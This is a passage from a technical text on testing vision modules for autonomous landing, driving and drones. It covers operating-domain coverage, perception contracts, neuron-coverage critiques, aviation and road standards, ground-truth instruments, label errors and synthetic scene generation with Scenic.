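| Yaw | −10° to 10° | heading relative to the runway |
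| Pitch | −8° to 0° | tilt of the nose relative to the horizon |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | sideways tilt of the wings |

Because two of the position parameters are angles, the permitted space is a cone that narrows towards the runway. When the aircraft is 5.6 km away, it may be almost 390 m to either side and between 213 and 369 m high. When it is 148 m away, it may be only 10 m to either side and between 6 and 10 m high.

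The cone describes only geometry, so Cappi and colleagues added further conditions. The runway must have the standard block of stripes at its start, it must be fully in view, and the aircraft must not be in the approach cone of a second runway. They included the last condition because a runway detector cannot choose between two parallel runways. They also limited the domain to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, the tool that produced their synthetic images, could not render bad weather or realistic nights. They have since added a flight simulator that can.

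Each such restriction raises coverage without new images, because it removes untested conditions from the set. This is legitimate if the system is actually switched off outside the domain. Cappi and colleagues cite a road-vehicle standard, ISO 34503, which makes the developer responsible for this. A pilot can judge whether it is clear daylight, but checking other limits may require an instrument or a database, and a limit offers no protection if nobody can check it during a flight.

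### From ranges to cells

To count coverage, the tester divides each range into levels, and every combination of levels forms a cell. Five levels for each of the six parameters give 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Adding the height of the sun, its direction, the haze and the wetness of the runway makes ten parameters, and the number of cells rises to

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

A simulator that renders one image per second would take 113 days to produce one image for each cell. Field images are impractical to collect for most cells, because an aircraft would have to be in a particular position in particular weather. One image per cell is also weak evidence, since each cell includes every runway in the world and every kind of landscape around it.

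The position of the boundaries matters too. Five equal steps of distance are each about 1,080 m long. As the aircraft approaches, the runway grows in the image by a quarter across the furthest step and more than eightfold across the nearest. Steps of equal ratio, with boundaries at roughly 148, 306, 631, 1,303, 2,690 and 5,556 m, would divide this change much more evenly. Spreading images evenly over distance tends to produce few in which the runway looks large. Cappi and colleagues found this shortage in their dataset and note that it could bias the training for the last part of the approach.

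Some cells are empty because their combination of conditions cannot occur. Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues addressed this in *An Experience Report on Requirements-Driven Model-Based Synthetic Vision Testing*, an early study of a camera system that spots other aircraft from a light plane. They wrote rules for their simulated world, such as that planes only fly forwards, and used a logic solver to check every proposed test against them. They also point out that coverage cannot be estimated until someone has named the variables and set their limits.

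Murschitz and colleagues used low-discrepancy sampling for continuous parameters. It spreads a given number of test points so that the untested gaps between them stay small, whereas purely random points form clumps and leave holes. The categorical parameters had few enough combinations to test them all. They rendered six types of sky over three types of ground, with five flight paths for each pair and no other aircraft in view, and counted false alarms. Most false alarms came from scenes with a city below, and simulated atmospheric effects reduced them. A test set with only clear air or only countryside would have given a misleading false-alarm rate.

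With ten parameters, the usual compromise is pairwise coverage, which requires every combination of levels for any two parameters to appear in at least one test. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and with five levels per parameter, each pair has 25 combinations, for a total of 1,125. Each test covers 45 of these, so fewer than fifty well-chosen tests are enough. The method comes from ordinary software testing, where one or two settings are often enough to trigger a fault.

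Pairwise coverage can miss faults that need three conditions at once. For example, a low sun might make the module fail only when the runway is wet and the aircraft is close. The ten parameters have 15,000 three-way combinations, and fifty tests can contain at most 6,000 of them. Even a covered pair may have occurred in just one image, where the other eight parameters were favourable. The scheme also assumes that the module behaves the same way throughout each level. In ordinary code, a programmer can often read off the value at which behaviour changes and put the level boundary there, but this value can't be read off from a neural network.

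### Removing conditions until the landing is safe

A tester can also use the behaviour of the whole system to decide which conditions belong in the operating domain. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm, DaRePC, that does this. The main example is again an aircraft that lands using a camera.

The aircraft begins its approach 2.3 km from touchdown at a height of 120 m. It descends at an angle of 3° and flies at 10 m/s, far slower than an airliner. The flight is simulated, but the vision module is the actual code of a prototype. A neural network marks known points of the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, and must abort the landing if it leaves them.

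Two numbers describe the light. Ambient brightness runs from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, and the sun's angle to the runway runs from −0.1 to 0.6 radians (about −6° to 34°). Normal light is a brightness of 1.0 and an angle of 0. DaRePC then works as follows:

1. Sample positions and lighting, run the module, and learn a contract from the results. Like the circles for the lane-keeping car, it has a centre and a radius, but the radius is just large enough to take in a chosen share of the module's estimates.
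2. Put the contract in place of the module, and calculate every state the aircraft could reach if it received any estimate that the contract allows.
3. If all these states are inside the boxes, stop. The remaining lighting conditions are the safe set.
4. If at some moment all of them are outside, stop and report the starting positions and lighting as a counterexample.
5. If some are inside and some outside, split the starting positions into smaller groups, remove lighting conditions under which the estimates are far from the ground truth, and learn a new contract.

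Normal light always stays in the set. Removing the worst conditions reduces the radius of the contract, so the aircraft can't stray as far in the next calculation. The contract starts from the module's actual errors, and the calculation in step 2 checks whether the aircraft can tolerate them.

For starting positions in a space 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high, the algorithm needed 12 rounds. The lighting conditions that it kept form an irregular shape. It removed most of those with a brightness below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a region with an almost normal brightness of 0.95 to 1.1 and the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians (14° to 23°). Li and colleagues found that glare there made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angles but a brightness of 0.4 to 0.6, the module worked reliably because the sun made up for the dim surroundings.

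They then simulated 30 landings with random starts and random light from the safe set, and all 30 met the requirement. Of 10 landings in light that DaRePC had removed, 8 failed to meet it. The other two met it because DaRePC removes any light it cannot show to be safe, and some of that light is harmless.

The safety proof strictly applies to the contract, not the module, because the theorem requires 100% conformance and Li and colleagues aimed for 90%. They set the number of samples by a standard formula, and measured conformance of 92.4% on 40,000 samples and 98.6% along the 30 landings. One landing left the region calculated to contain it, although it stayed inside the boxes. In practice, an occasional bad estimate may do little harm, because a better one soon follows and the controller corrects the course. The 30 landings support this view, but a fault that spoils one landing in a hundred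 would probably not have appeared among them.

A larger set of starting positions, with heights from 100 to 140 m, produced a counterexample. After five splits and eight removals, DaRePC reported a group of starts from which all 30 simulated landings failed. By then, the lighting range had narrowed around normal conditions, so the starting position was probably the main cause. A search that varied only the weather could not have found this.

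In the second case study, a drone flies through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulation of the researchers' laboratory. The two operating conditions are fog and ambient light, and the module was so sensitive to them that Li and colleagues lowered the target conformance to 70%. After 23 rounds, the safe set was a rounded region around clear, bright conditions, with no pockets. All 20 simulated flights inside it succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside it failed. Safe sets are therefore not always irregular, but the tester can't know their shape in advance.

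### What a test of the extremes would have missed

Testing each parameter only at its extremes can miss failures in the middle of its range. In the landing study, this approach would test four combinations of brightness and sun angle, all at the very dark or very bright end. The tester would probably see failures, cut the brightness range to something like 0.6 to 1.15, and declare the rest safe, even though it contains the glare pocket.

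A regular grid is better but not reliable. The pocket is 0.15 wide in both directions and takes up about 3% of the full range of lighting. With five evenly spaced levels per parameter, the grid has 25 points, and only one touches the pocket, at its corner. The steps are 0.25 in brightness and 0.175 in angle, both wider than the pocket, so a slightly shifted grid could miss it. Eight levels of brightness and six of angle would guarantee a point in the pocket with only 48 points, but eight levels for each of ten parameters would require more than a billion.

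Because of the pocket of glare, the operating domain has to specify brightness and sun angle jointly. If it listed a separate range for each, allowing near-normal brightness and all sun angles would include the glare, while ruling out every angle from 14° to 23° would exclude dim conditions in which the module worked well. Someone also has to be able to measure both quantities in the air, so the simulator's brightness scale would first have to be converted into units that a light meter can read.

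Two lighting parameters also leave out most of the things that change an image of a runway. Li and colleagues ran similar analyses with fog and rain but omitted them from the paper for lack of space. Puddles, snow, tyre marks and a dirty lens would all need separate parameters. DaRePC can find unexpected combinations of its existing parameters but cannot identify missing ones.

### Coverage inside the network

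Some researchers have tried to avoid the list of parameters by measuring what the tests do inside the network. The idea comes from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. Code coverage is of little use here, because a network runs practically the same lines for every image. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage in its place. A neuron is one of the small computing units that make up the network, and it outputs a number for each image. For a set of test images and a threshold t,

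neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test image) ÷ (all neurons).

Neuron outputs are scaled to between 0 and 1 within each layer of the network. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which four of six neurons exceed a threshold of 0, so coverage is 67%. Only one exceeds 0.75, so the same test's coverage at that threshold is 17%. In *DeepXplore*, a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits reached between 57.7% and 83.6% coverage, depending on the network.

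Neuron coverage is useful only if test sets with higher coverage find more faults. To check this, Harel-Canada and colleagues took two standard attack algorithms, which alter an image slightly until the network gets it wrong, and added a term to activate more neurons. They generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, two of which predict steering angles from road images. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the number of successful attacks, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also correlated with less natural images in 44 of the 64.

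A "fault" in this study is a successful attack, so the results do not directly concern failures in fog or glare. Harel-Canada and colleagues also say that they do not consider neuron coverage useless, but they warn against using it as the goal when generating tests. Other studies reach similar conclusions, however. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its result in its title. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment by Yan and colleagues, who retrained networks on images from a coverage-driven search and found that the networks' quality did not rise with coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier successes. The search methods were designed to find images that fool the network, and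 would probably have found them regardless of coverage.

One response was to measure coverage more finely. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares six measures on image classifiers and a network for taxiing aircraft. One measure divides each neuron's usual range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Others count outputs beyond that range. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) focuses on the parts of a layer that matter most to the network's decisions.

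In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed neural coverage (NLC), which is computed over a whole layer. It adds up how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how strongly they vary together, with no thresholds to choose. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, argue that NLC is not really a coverage measure. Adding tests can lower the score, even for a single neuron. If two test images produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

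Yuan and colleagues proposed updating the NLC value only when it increases. The score then depends on the order of the tests. The same four images give 100 if the large outputs come first and 62.5 if the small ones do. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, order alone lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so it cannot be converted to a percentage or used to decide when to stop testing. These problems seem to rule it out for reporting coverage in a safety argument, but they matter less if it is only used as a rough measure of how varied a test set is.

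Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that testers should combine measures based on the network's structure with measures independent of it. Kim and colleagues describe a later structure-independent method in which a second network compresses each image into a few learned features, and the tester counts combinations of feature values as one would count cells. They report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. However, learned features usually have no names, so an empty cell for "feature 3 high, feature 7 low" is much harder to act on than one for "low sun, wet runway", where the tester knows what to photograph.

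The largest recent comparison, *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026), suggests that the choice among these measures makes little difference to the faults found. It studies fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly alters existing images (by adding fog or blur or changing the brightness, for example) and keeps the altered images that raise coverage. *FuzzInsight* tests 84 configurations, combining seven coverage measures, three ways of choosing the next image to alter, and four sets of small images.

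Whichever measure guided the search, the others rose to similar levels. On a set of photographs in 100 categories, a search guided by the section-counting measure reached 75.8% on that measure, while a search guided by a much simpler measure reached 79.8% on section counting. Retraining on the failing images also gave similar improvements for all seven measures. But the search took about two hours on average with the simplest measure and more than two days with section counting.

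The choice of starting images mattered more. One older method found failures from only 7% of the available images because it kept reusing the same few. A network retrained on its output lost almost 43 percentage points of accuracy on the original photographs. A method that limited how often each image could be used found failures from 78% of the starting images on average, and retraining on its output slightly raised accuracy on the same photographs.

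All 84 configurations used some coverage measure, so the study does not show that coverage guidance is better than none. The networks were also small classifiers, not modules that estimate a distance. The fastest measure has the same main defects as NLC. It is the average distance inside the network between the test images and the centre of their category, so adding ordinary images can lower it, and it has no upper limit. These defects do no harm in a search, but they make the measure unsuitable for reporting how much has been tested. For a vision module with a contract, named conditions are a better basis for coverage, and measures inside the network are at most a reason to look for images that the named conditions miss.

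### What the standards require

Aviation and road-vehicle standards likewise tie coverage to the operating domain. The aviation document is ED-324/ARP6983, a joint project of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. It was still unpublished when Cappi and colleagues described it in 2024, so the wording may have changed. By their account, the draft requires datasets to be complete and representative. A dataset is complete to the extent that it covers the operating domain "according to the specified criteria". It is representative if it covers the full range of each parameter and matches a specified distribution. For example, a set with equal numbers of images at noon and at dusk might be complete without being representative of an airport where nearly all landings are by day.

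The developer must trace every part of the domain to data, trace all data back to the domain, and consider unusual cases such as outliers. The definition of completeness sets no minimum percentage or number of levels. An applicant could meet it with five or fifty levels per parameter, but would have to justify the choice to the certification authority.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, and developers have to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios of both the known and unknown kinds. A table of cells helps only with known hazardous scenarios. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, specifically covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is agreement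 on a full standard.

Cappi and colleagues checked their own dataset against the aviation requirements. The synthetic positions filled the landing cone, the airports were spread around the world, and the training and test images matched closely in the runway's size and position in the picture. However, the runway tended to appear slightly lower and further to the right in the field images, which came from videos of real landings, than in the synthetic ones, apparently because of where the cameras were mounted in the cockpits.

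## Collecting field images with known ground truth

Once the operating conditions are listed, a tester can record images from real use and pair each with a trustworthy value for whatever the vision module has to estimate. Most of the effort goes into deciding where and when to record, and into measuring the ground truth precisely enough to judge the module by it.

### Choosing routes, days and hours

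Test results carry over to real use only if the recordings resemble it. The tester therefore starts from a record of expected use, such as a delivery fleet's trip logs or an airport's timetable, and draws routes, days and hours from it at random. Without such a draw, one kind of driving can dominate the recordings. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) studied a vehicle detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They had 199,645 data points from motorways and 863 from city streets, less than half a percent of the total. They concluded that they needed more data to determine whether the type of road affected how many vehicles the detector missed.

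A random draw yields few images of uncommon conditions. If 2% of trips take place at dusk, a set of 10,000 images will contain about 200 dusk images. The tester can schedule extra drives at dusk but must mark them in the log, because later calculations have to correct for the oversampling.

The next decision is which recordings to keep for testing. A camera that takes twenty images a second produces long runs of near-duplicates. If engineers shuffle all the images and put 80% into the training set, 96% of the test images (1 − 0.2²) will have the frame just before or just after them in the training set, and the module can score well by memorizing that stretch of road. Assigning each drive entirely to training or testing avoids splitting near-duplicates between the two sets, but the training set may still contain the same bridge and lane paint from another drive.

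Testers should hold out whole sites and whole days to check whether the module works in new places and in new light and weather. For a shuttle bus that will only ever run on one route, they need to hold out only days.

Engineers also have to keep the test images out of every decision about the module, including setting thresholds and choosing between two versions. Once they retrain the module on the images it failed on, those images are training data, and the next test needs new recordings.

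### Instruments for the ground truth

The reference instrument must be independent of the module. If the reference position comes from navigation software that already uses the module's estimates, both can be wrong in the same way, and the comparison will not show the error. *PASS* (2026), a simulation system for aircraft approaches, meets this requirement by using surveyed coordinates for the runway's corners and a true flight path that does not depend on any vision or navigation software. For each image, a calibrated camera model calculates where the corners should appear. The module's error is the distance in pixels between these points and the corners it found. The same calculation works for a real flight if an independent instrument supplies the path.

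Outdoors, that instrument is usually a satellite receiver with real-time kinematic (RTK) correction. A second receiver at a known point measures the errors in the satellite signals and transmits corrections, which reduces the position error to a few centimetres under an open sky. *ForVis* (2026), a set of drone recordings from forests, uses only positions that the receiver marked "fixed" as ground truth. This worked over a meadow and above the trees. Under the canopy, fixed positions were intermittent, so *ForVis* does not use them as ground truth there. Instead, it reports whether the calculated path was consistent when the drone returned to a place it had already visited.

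Gaps in the reference positions can bias a test. Trees, tunnels and tall buildings block satellite signals and also change the light. If the tester drops every image without a valid position, the remaining images show more open sky than images from real use do, and the test may leave out the dark stretches entirely.

Indoors, researchers can use motion capture, in which fixed cameras track markers on the vehicle to within millimetres. In *Borrowed Eyes* (2026), a walking robot locates a small drone with a camera on its arm and sends the drone its position. Motion capture recorded the flights for evaluation and otherwise served only as a safety fallback. On average, the drone was 78 mm from its commanded position on low flights and 109 mm away at a height of 2 m. Both attempts at 2.5 m ended in an automatic landing during the climb.

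Those distances combine two errors, because the drone may receive a wrong position estimate and may also fail to follow a correct command. A perception contract concerns only the position estimate. *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026), a study of indoor drone flights, reports the two errors separately. Estimation error is the estimate minus the motion-capture value, and control error is the desired path minus the measured one. To separate the errors, the tester has to log the module's output for every image.

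*FalconWing* (2025) reports ten real landings of a very light model aircraft in an arena without motion capture. The researchers coated the landing gear with powder and measured the marks it left on the runway. This cheaply and independently measures where the aircraft touched down, but it yields only one number per landing. That number reflects the performance of the whole system, so it can't show which of the module's estimates during the descent were good.

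Each ground-truth position must also match the moment the image was taken. If a car drifts sideways at 1 m/s during a lane change and the clocks of the camera and receiver differ by 50 milliseconds, the ground truth is off by 5 cm. An airliner at 70 m/s covers 3.5 m in that time. Satellite signals carry a precise time that every device can share. *RTK-Vision PPO for Autonomous Micro UAV Recovery on an Airborne Carrier* (2026), in which a small drone returns to a larger one in mid-air, used satellite time to align the logs of both aircraft. It also measured each aircraft's height from the ground separately, because the two navigation systems started from different zero points.

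The instrument's position matters as well. Suppose the satellite antenna sits 2 m behind the point on the car that the controller uses. When the car is turned by 7 degrees, the antenna is 24 cm to one side of that point, an error larger than many tolerances. The tester has to measure the antenna's offset from that point and correct for it in every image.

### How measurement error enters the verdict

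Every reference instrument has some error. Suppose the contract allows an error of 0.20 m and the instrument is accurate to within 0.05 m. The true error of the estimate then lies within 0.05 m of the measured error. A measured error of up to 0.15 m is therefore a certain pass, one above 0.25 m is a certain failure, and anything in between is undecided.

The tester should report the certain passes, undecided cases and certain failures separately. If 1,000 images give 940 certain passes, 50 undecided cases and 10 certain failures, conformance on this set is between 94% and 99%. Comparing each measured error directly with the 0.20 m limit would give a single figure and hide this uncertainty.

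The 0.05 m must be a limit that the instrument's error almost never exceeds. Data sheets often give a standard deviation instead, and normally distributed errors exceed one standard deviation about a third of the time. If 5 cm is the standard deviation, a cautious limit is three times that, or 15 cm, and only measured errors up to 5 cm are certain to meet the 20 cm contract. Forest is also a poor place to test this contract, because *ForVis* cites RTK errors of up to 12 cm under trees, which would leave every measured error between 8 and 32 cm undecided.

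A contract with several variables needs the same treatment, but the tester has to check every ground truth within the instrument's error. In the lane-keeping pair that passed earlier, the car was 1.15 m left of centre with a heading of −0.12 radians, and the estimates were −0.90 and 0.12. The deciding condition is y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859, and the left side is 0.91. If the position can be wrong by 5 cm but the heading is exact, the left side could be as low as 0.86, and the pair still passes. If the heading can also be wrong by 0.01 radians (about half a degree), the left side could be 0.85, and the verdict becomes undecided.

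### Labels drawn by people

People supply the ground truth for modules that name objects, because no instrument can measure whether an image contains a pedestrian. They draw a box around each object and choose its category, and they make mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that looked wrong, and five people then judged each flagged example, or each of a random sample in the largest sets. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong. Among the image sets, the rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches, and it was almost 6% for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs. These figures are minimums because nobody rechecked the labels the algorithm had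 not flagged.

Even a few percent of wrong labels can greatly inflate the measured failure rate of a module that rarely fails. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of images and 3% of the labels are wrong. Where the label is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure, so the measured failure rate is about 3.9%, and three quarters of the apparent failures are labelling mistakes. Testers should recheck a random sample of passes as well as the failures, because a module trained on labels from the same source may have learned the same mistakes and so pass with a wrong answer.

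Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting wrong labels did not change the ranking of models on the two image sets they studied in detail. But on the mislabelled images alone, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and matched the corrected labels less often. On ImageNet, a small network would overtake a larger one if mislabelled examples became 6% more prevalent.

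Boxes are harder to label correctly than categories because annotators can overlook an object entirely. If a pedestrian is unlabelled, detecting it counts as a false alarm and missing it doesn't count as an error. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, the collection of road recordings that Tanaka and colleagues used for their stopping rule, and found that at least 18% were missing or inaccurate. Deciding whether each box really held a pedestrian took 48 answers on average and about two minutes of human work, not including the time to draw the box.

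The same group then relabelled four collections for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026). The table gives errors as a share of the original labels. An error is "clear" if the object is at least 40 pixels high and the annotators' answers give its category a probability of at least 80%.

| Collection | Missing, all sizes | Missing, clear | Badly placed box, clear | Wrong category, clear |
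|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (roads) | 57.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes (streets) | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 44.1% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 11.6% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |

The 57.4% for KITTI overstates how careless the annotators were, because the new labels include objects that KITTI's creators deliberately left unlabelled in regions marked "don't care". The clear errors are a fairer measure, and for KITTI they still add up to about 9%.

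On KITTI, the new labels lowered the score of a detector fine-tuned on the original labels from 74.7 to 26.7 points (out of 100). They raised the score of Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects from a written description, from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings of detectors as largely stable, which is fair for the other collections, but on KITTI Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first. The fine-tuned detectors had probably learned to ignore certain objects that KITTI's original labels leave out. A tester should therefore write the labelling rule before anyone draws a box, and base it on what the system needs. For example, a pedestrian 150 m away need not count if the car can stop within 40 m.

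Software can't yet replace people in checking labels. In the 2025 study, even the best automatic methods missed up to 66% of the label errors. In 2026, a simple method, listing the detections that match no label and checking the most confident first, did better than three specialised ones. On KITTI it found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its suggestions were right, but on Cityscapes it found 44% of the errors, and 28% of its suggestions were right. For a safety test, people have to review the images themselves, or at least a random sample large enough to estimate the error rate.

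### A million images of real approaches

*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign at Airbus that used more than a million images from cameras on board aircraft at several airports. Each image sequence begins about 6 km from the runway and continues through touchdown, and the set includes day, dusk, dawn and night. As in the landing study by Li and colleagues, the vision module derives the aircraft's position from marked points, here the runway's four corners. For each corner, it also outputs an ellipse that should contain the true corner with a stated probability. The ground truth for position comes from differential GPS, which, like RTK, corrects satellite positions with data from a fixed station.

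The ellipses matched the actual errors in the image well, but the uncertainty of the calculated position was less reliable. Klushyn and colleagues give two reasons. At long range the runway covers few pixels, so a small error in the image grows into a large position error that their approximation does not capture. The calculation also treats the camera's lens data and mounting angle as exact. By trigonometry, a mounting error of 0.1 degrees causes a sideways error of about 5 m at a distance of 3 km, but only 26 cm at 150 m. The same problem arises when comparing a runway module's output with surveyed corners, so distant images need a wider undecided band.

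In fog at Charlotte, which was outside the training conditions, the module failed in several frames, and its uncertainty estimates did not consistently rise when it failed. This was the most useful finding, and more clear-weather flights would not have revealed it.

The good results probably apply best to airports in the module's training data. The published description divides the images into 80% for training, 10% for testing and the rest for tuning and calibration, and doesn't mention holding out any airport. At ten images a second and 70 m/s, a million images would cover only about 1,200 approaches. The study shows how well the module estimates its own errors, but without a perception contract it can't show what share of the estimates were accurate enough for a landing. Outsiders can't calculate that share either, because the images are proprietary. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a collection of runway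 images for research, notes that landing studies typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely describe their operating domain in detail.

### What field recordings miss

An event that occurs once in 100,000 images is absent from a random sample of 100,000 with probability

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.37.

If a condition appears in one of every 100,000 images, a tester needs about 300,000 independent images for a 95% chance of at least one example. Driving footage requires more, because neighbouring frames are not independent. At twenty images a second, 100,000 images take 83 minutes to record. But if each occurrence lasts two seconds and fills 40 frames, the condition occurs only about once in 56 hours of driving. A tester who records for a day will most likely miss it, and a single occurrence would provide 40 images of the same incident.

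Recordings also miss the positions that matter most to the contract. A vision module's errors can leave the car a metre off centre or badly turned, but a careful human driver usually stays near the middle of the lane, where no estimate can break the relaxed invariant. Testers can drive off centre on a closed track to record some of the missing images, but the setting looks less like the real road. Severe weather is also scarce in recordings because people avoid driving in it.

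### Searching recordings for rare conditions

Large archives contain rare cases, but they are hard to find. A tester can search for some of them without using the images. The time and place of a recording determine the height and direction of the sun, and weather records show when it rained, so the tester can list every drive into a low sun on a wet road. If the archive includes ground truth, the tester can also run the module on every image and look at the largest errors. The first search finds only conditions that someone has already thought of, and the second doesn't show what the errors have in common.

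Adee and colleagues tried to find conditions that nobody had listed. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. Experts drew the diagram, assuming that the lidar detector was more likely to miss a vehicle if another object hid it, if only part of it was in range, or if there were reflections, and that weather acted through the lighting and the road surface. The researchers then filled in the probabilities by counting cases in 80% of the data.

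They used the other 20% to look for surprising outcomes, such as a missed vehicle that was fully visible when the network gave a very low probability of missing such vehicles. They called an outcome rare if outcomes at least as improbable made up less than 5% of the training data, and they flagged a scene if more than 5% of its vehicles had rare outcomes. For example, they would flag a scene with 20 vehicles and three rare misses. On average this flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for experts to examine one by one.

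The experts reviewed 62 scenes flagged for missed vehicles and could suggest a new condition in 33 of them. They cited dense traffic and unusual vehicle dimensions 20 times each, and cars loaded on a trailer five times. They blamed a mistake in the ground truth eight times, so a search for rare conditions also finds label errors. The researchers then added some of the suggestions to the diagram and repeated the test. Adding traffic density reduced the number of flagged scenes by about a quarter, and the experts accepted it as a cause. Adding the vehicles' activity (parked, stopped or moving) increased the number by 29%, and they rejected it.

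The method greatly reduces the experts' work, but it can only find conditions that occur in the recordings. It also assumes that the rare scenes are in the test set and absent from the training set. Adee and colleagues divided the data at random, so a rare condition could easily be in both, and the network would then treat some of the resulting misses as normal. They could not check the cars on trailers because the data had no label for them. They also acknowledge that a third factor might explain the effect of traffic density, and that repeating the procedure many times would not show that the list of conditions is complete.

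Searching the archive for suspicious images distorts the measured failure rate. Suppose a module fails on 1,000 of a million recorded images, or 0.1%. A search picks out 10,000 suspicious images, and the module fails on 600 of them. The failure rate in the selected set is 6%, sixty times the rate in the archive, and the search misses the other 400 failures. The tester should use the selected images to find faults and keep a separate random sample of the archive to estimate the failure rate.

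Selected images can also mislead engineers who are comparing two versions of a module. If the images were chosen because the old version failed on them, the old version scores zero. A new version that is no better overall but fails on different images will look like a large improvement.

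## Generating borderline and rare-event images

Synthetic images can supply the rare conditions and off-centre positions that field recordings lack. A computer can produce any number of them, so the tester mainly has to decide which to make and where their ground truth will come from. Astorga and colleagues recommend generating borderline cases, but "borderline" has three meanings, and each leads to a different test set.

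### Three meanings of "borderline"

An image can be borderline because it is near the edge of the operating domain. Suppose the lane-keeping car may drive only while the sun is at least 5 degrees above the horizon. An image with the sun at 5.1 degrees is borderline, even if the module estimates the car's position perfectly.

An image can also be near the limit of the contract, where the module's estimate only just passes. For example, when a car is 0.90 m left of centre with a heading of −0.12 radians and the module estimates the heading correctly, the published contract accepts a distance estimate of −0.74 m and rejects −0.73 m. The image that produces the −0.74 m estimate may show an ordinary road at noon.

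Finally, an image can be borderline because a small change to it would greatly change the module's output. Suppose a strip of tar runs beside the lane paint, and with slightly more contrast the module would follow the tar. Its distance estimate would jump from −0.90 to −1.10 m, although the contract accepts both values.

A test set built for one of these meanings can miss cases that fit the others. In Li and colleagues' landing study, the glare pocket lay in the middle of the lighting range, so images from the extremes would have missed it. Images near a change in output do not include confident mistakes. If a detector classifies a pedestrian in dark clothes as part of a hedge with 99% confidence, no slight alteration to the image will change its answer, but the car could still hit the pedestrian. Which images are near the limit of the contract depends on the current module. Many of them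 will no longer be near it after engineers retrain the module, but retraining does not move the edge of the domain.

The safety theorem requires only that the estimates satisfy the contract. A tester should therefore look mainly for images at the contract's limit, and use the other two kinds of image to find starting points for that search.

### Rendering scenes from a program

A renderer gives the tester the most control. The tester chooses the car's position, the weather and the time of day, and the ground truth is exact because it is one of the inputs. In the runway simulator *PASS*, the virtual cameras follow the same trajectory files that serve as the ground truth, so the images and the ground truth cannot get out of sync, as they can when the clocks of a real camera and a satellite receiver drift apart.

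To make thousands of different images, the tester needs a rule for choosing the settings. Purely random choices work badly because some cars scattered at random over a road will face sideways or overlap. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) introduced a programming language for writing such rules. A Scenic program describes a kind of scene, such as bumper-to-bumper traffic, and leaves some of its details to chance.

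One line of Scenic can place a car 20 to 40 m ahead of the camera and up to 10 m to either side, with every position equally likely. Defaults set any properties the line doesn't specify. In the researchers' library for the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, a car by default faces along the road, is equally likely to be any of 13 models, and has a colour chosen according to statistics of real cars. The time of day and the weather, which can be any of the game's 14 types, apply to the whole scene.

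The program can also include requirements, for example that every car must be entirely on the road. The computer draws a value for each random detail, checks the requirements, and starts again if any fails. Scenes that meet the requirements keep their relative probabilities, so a scene that was twice as likely as another before the check is still twice as likely after it.

This procedure can waste many draws. Scenic therefore first removes positions that can never be valid, such as points so close to the kerb that part of the car would stick out. This speeds up sampling without changing the distribution. Fremont and colleagues report that this step can cut the number of draws to a third or less, and that all reasonable scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred draws, or a few seconds, per scene.

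Their best-known experiment concerns cars that partly hide each other. A program only a few lines long places one car in view of the camera and a second car 4 to 10 m behind it, shifted 1.25 to 2.75 m left or right so that part of it shows. All the cars, including the one with the camera, may point up to 10 degrees away from the direction of the road.

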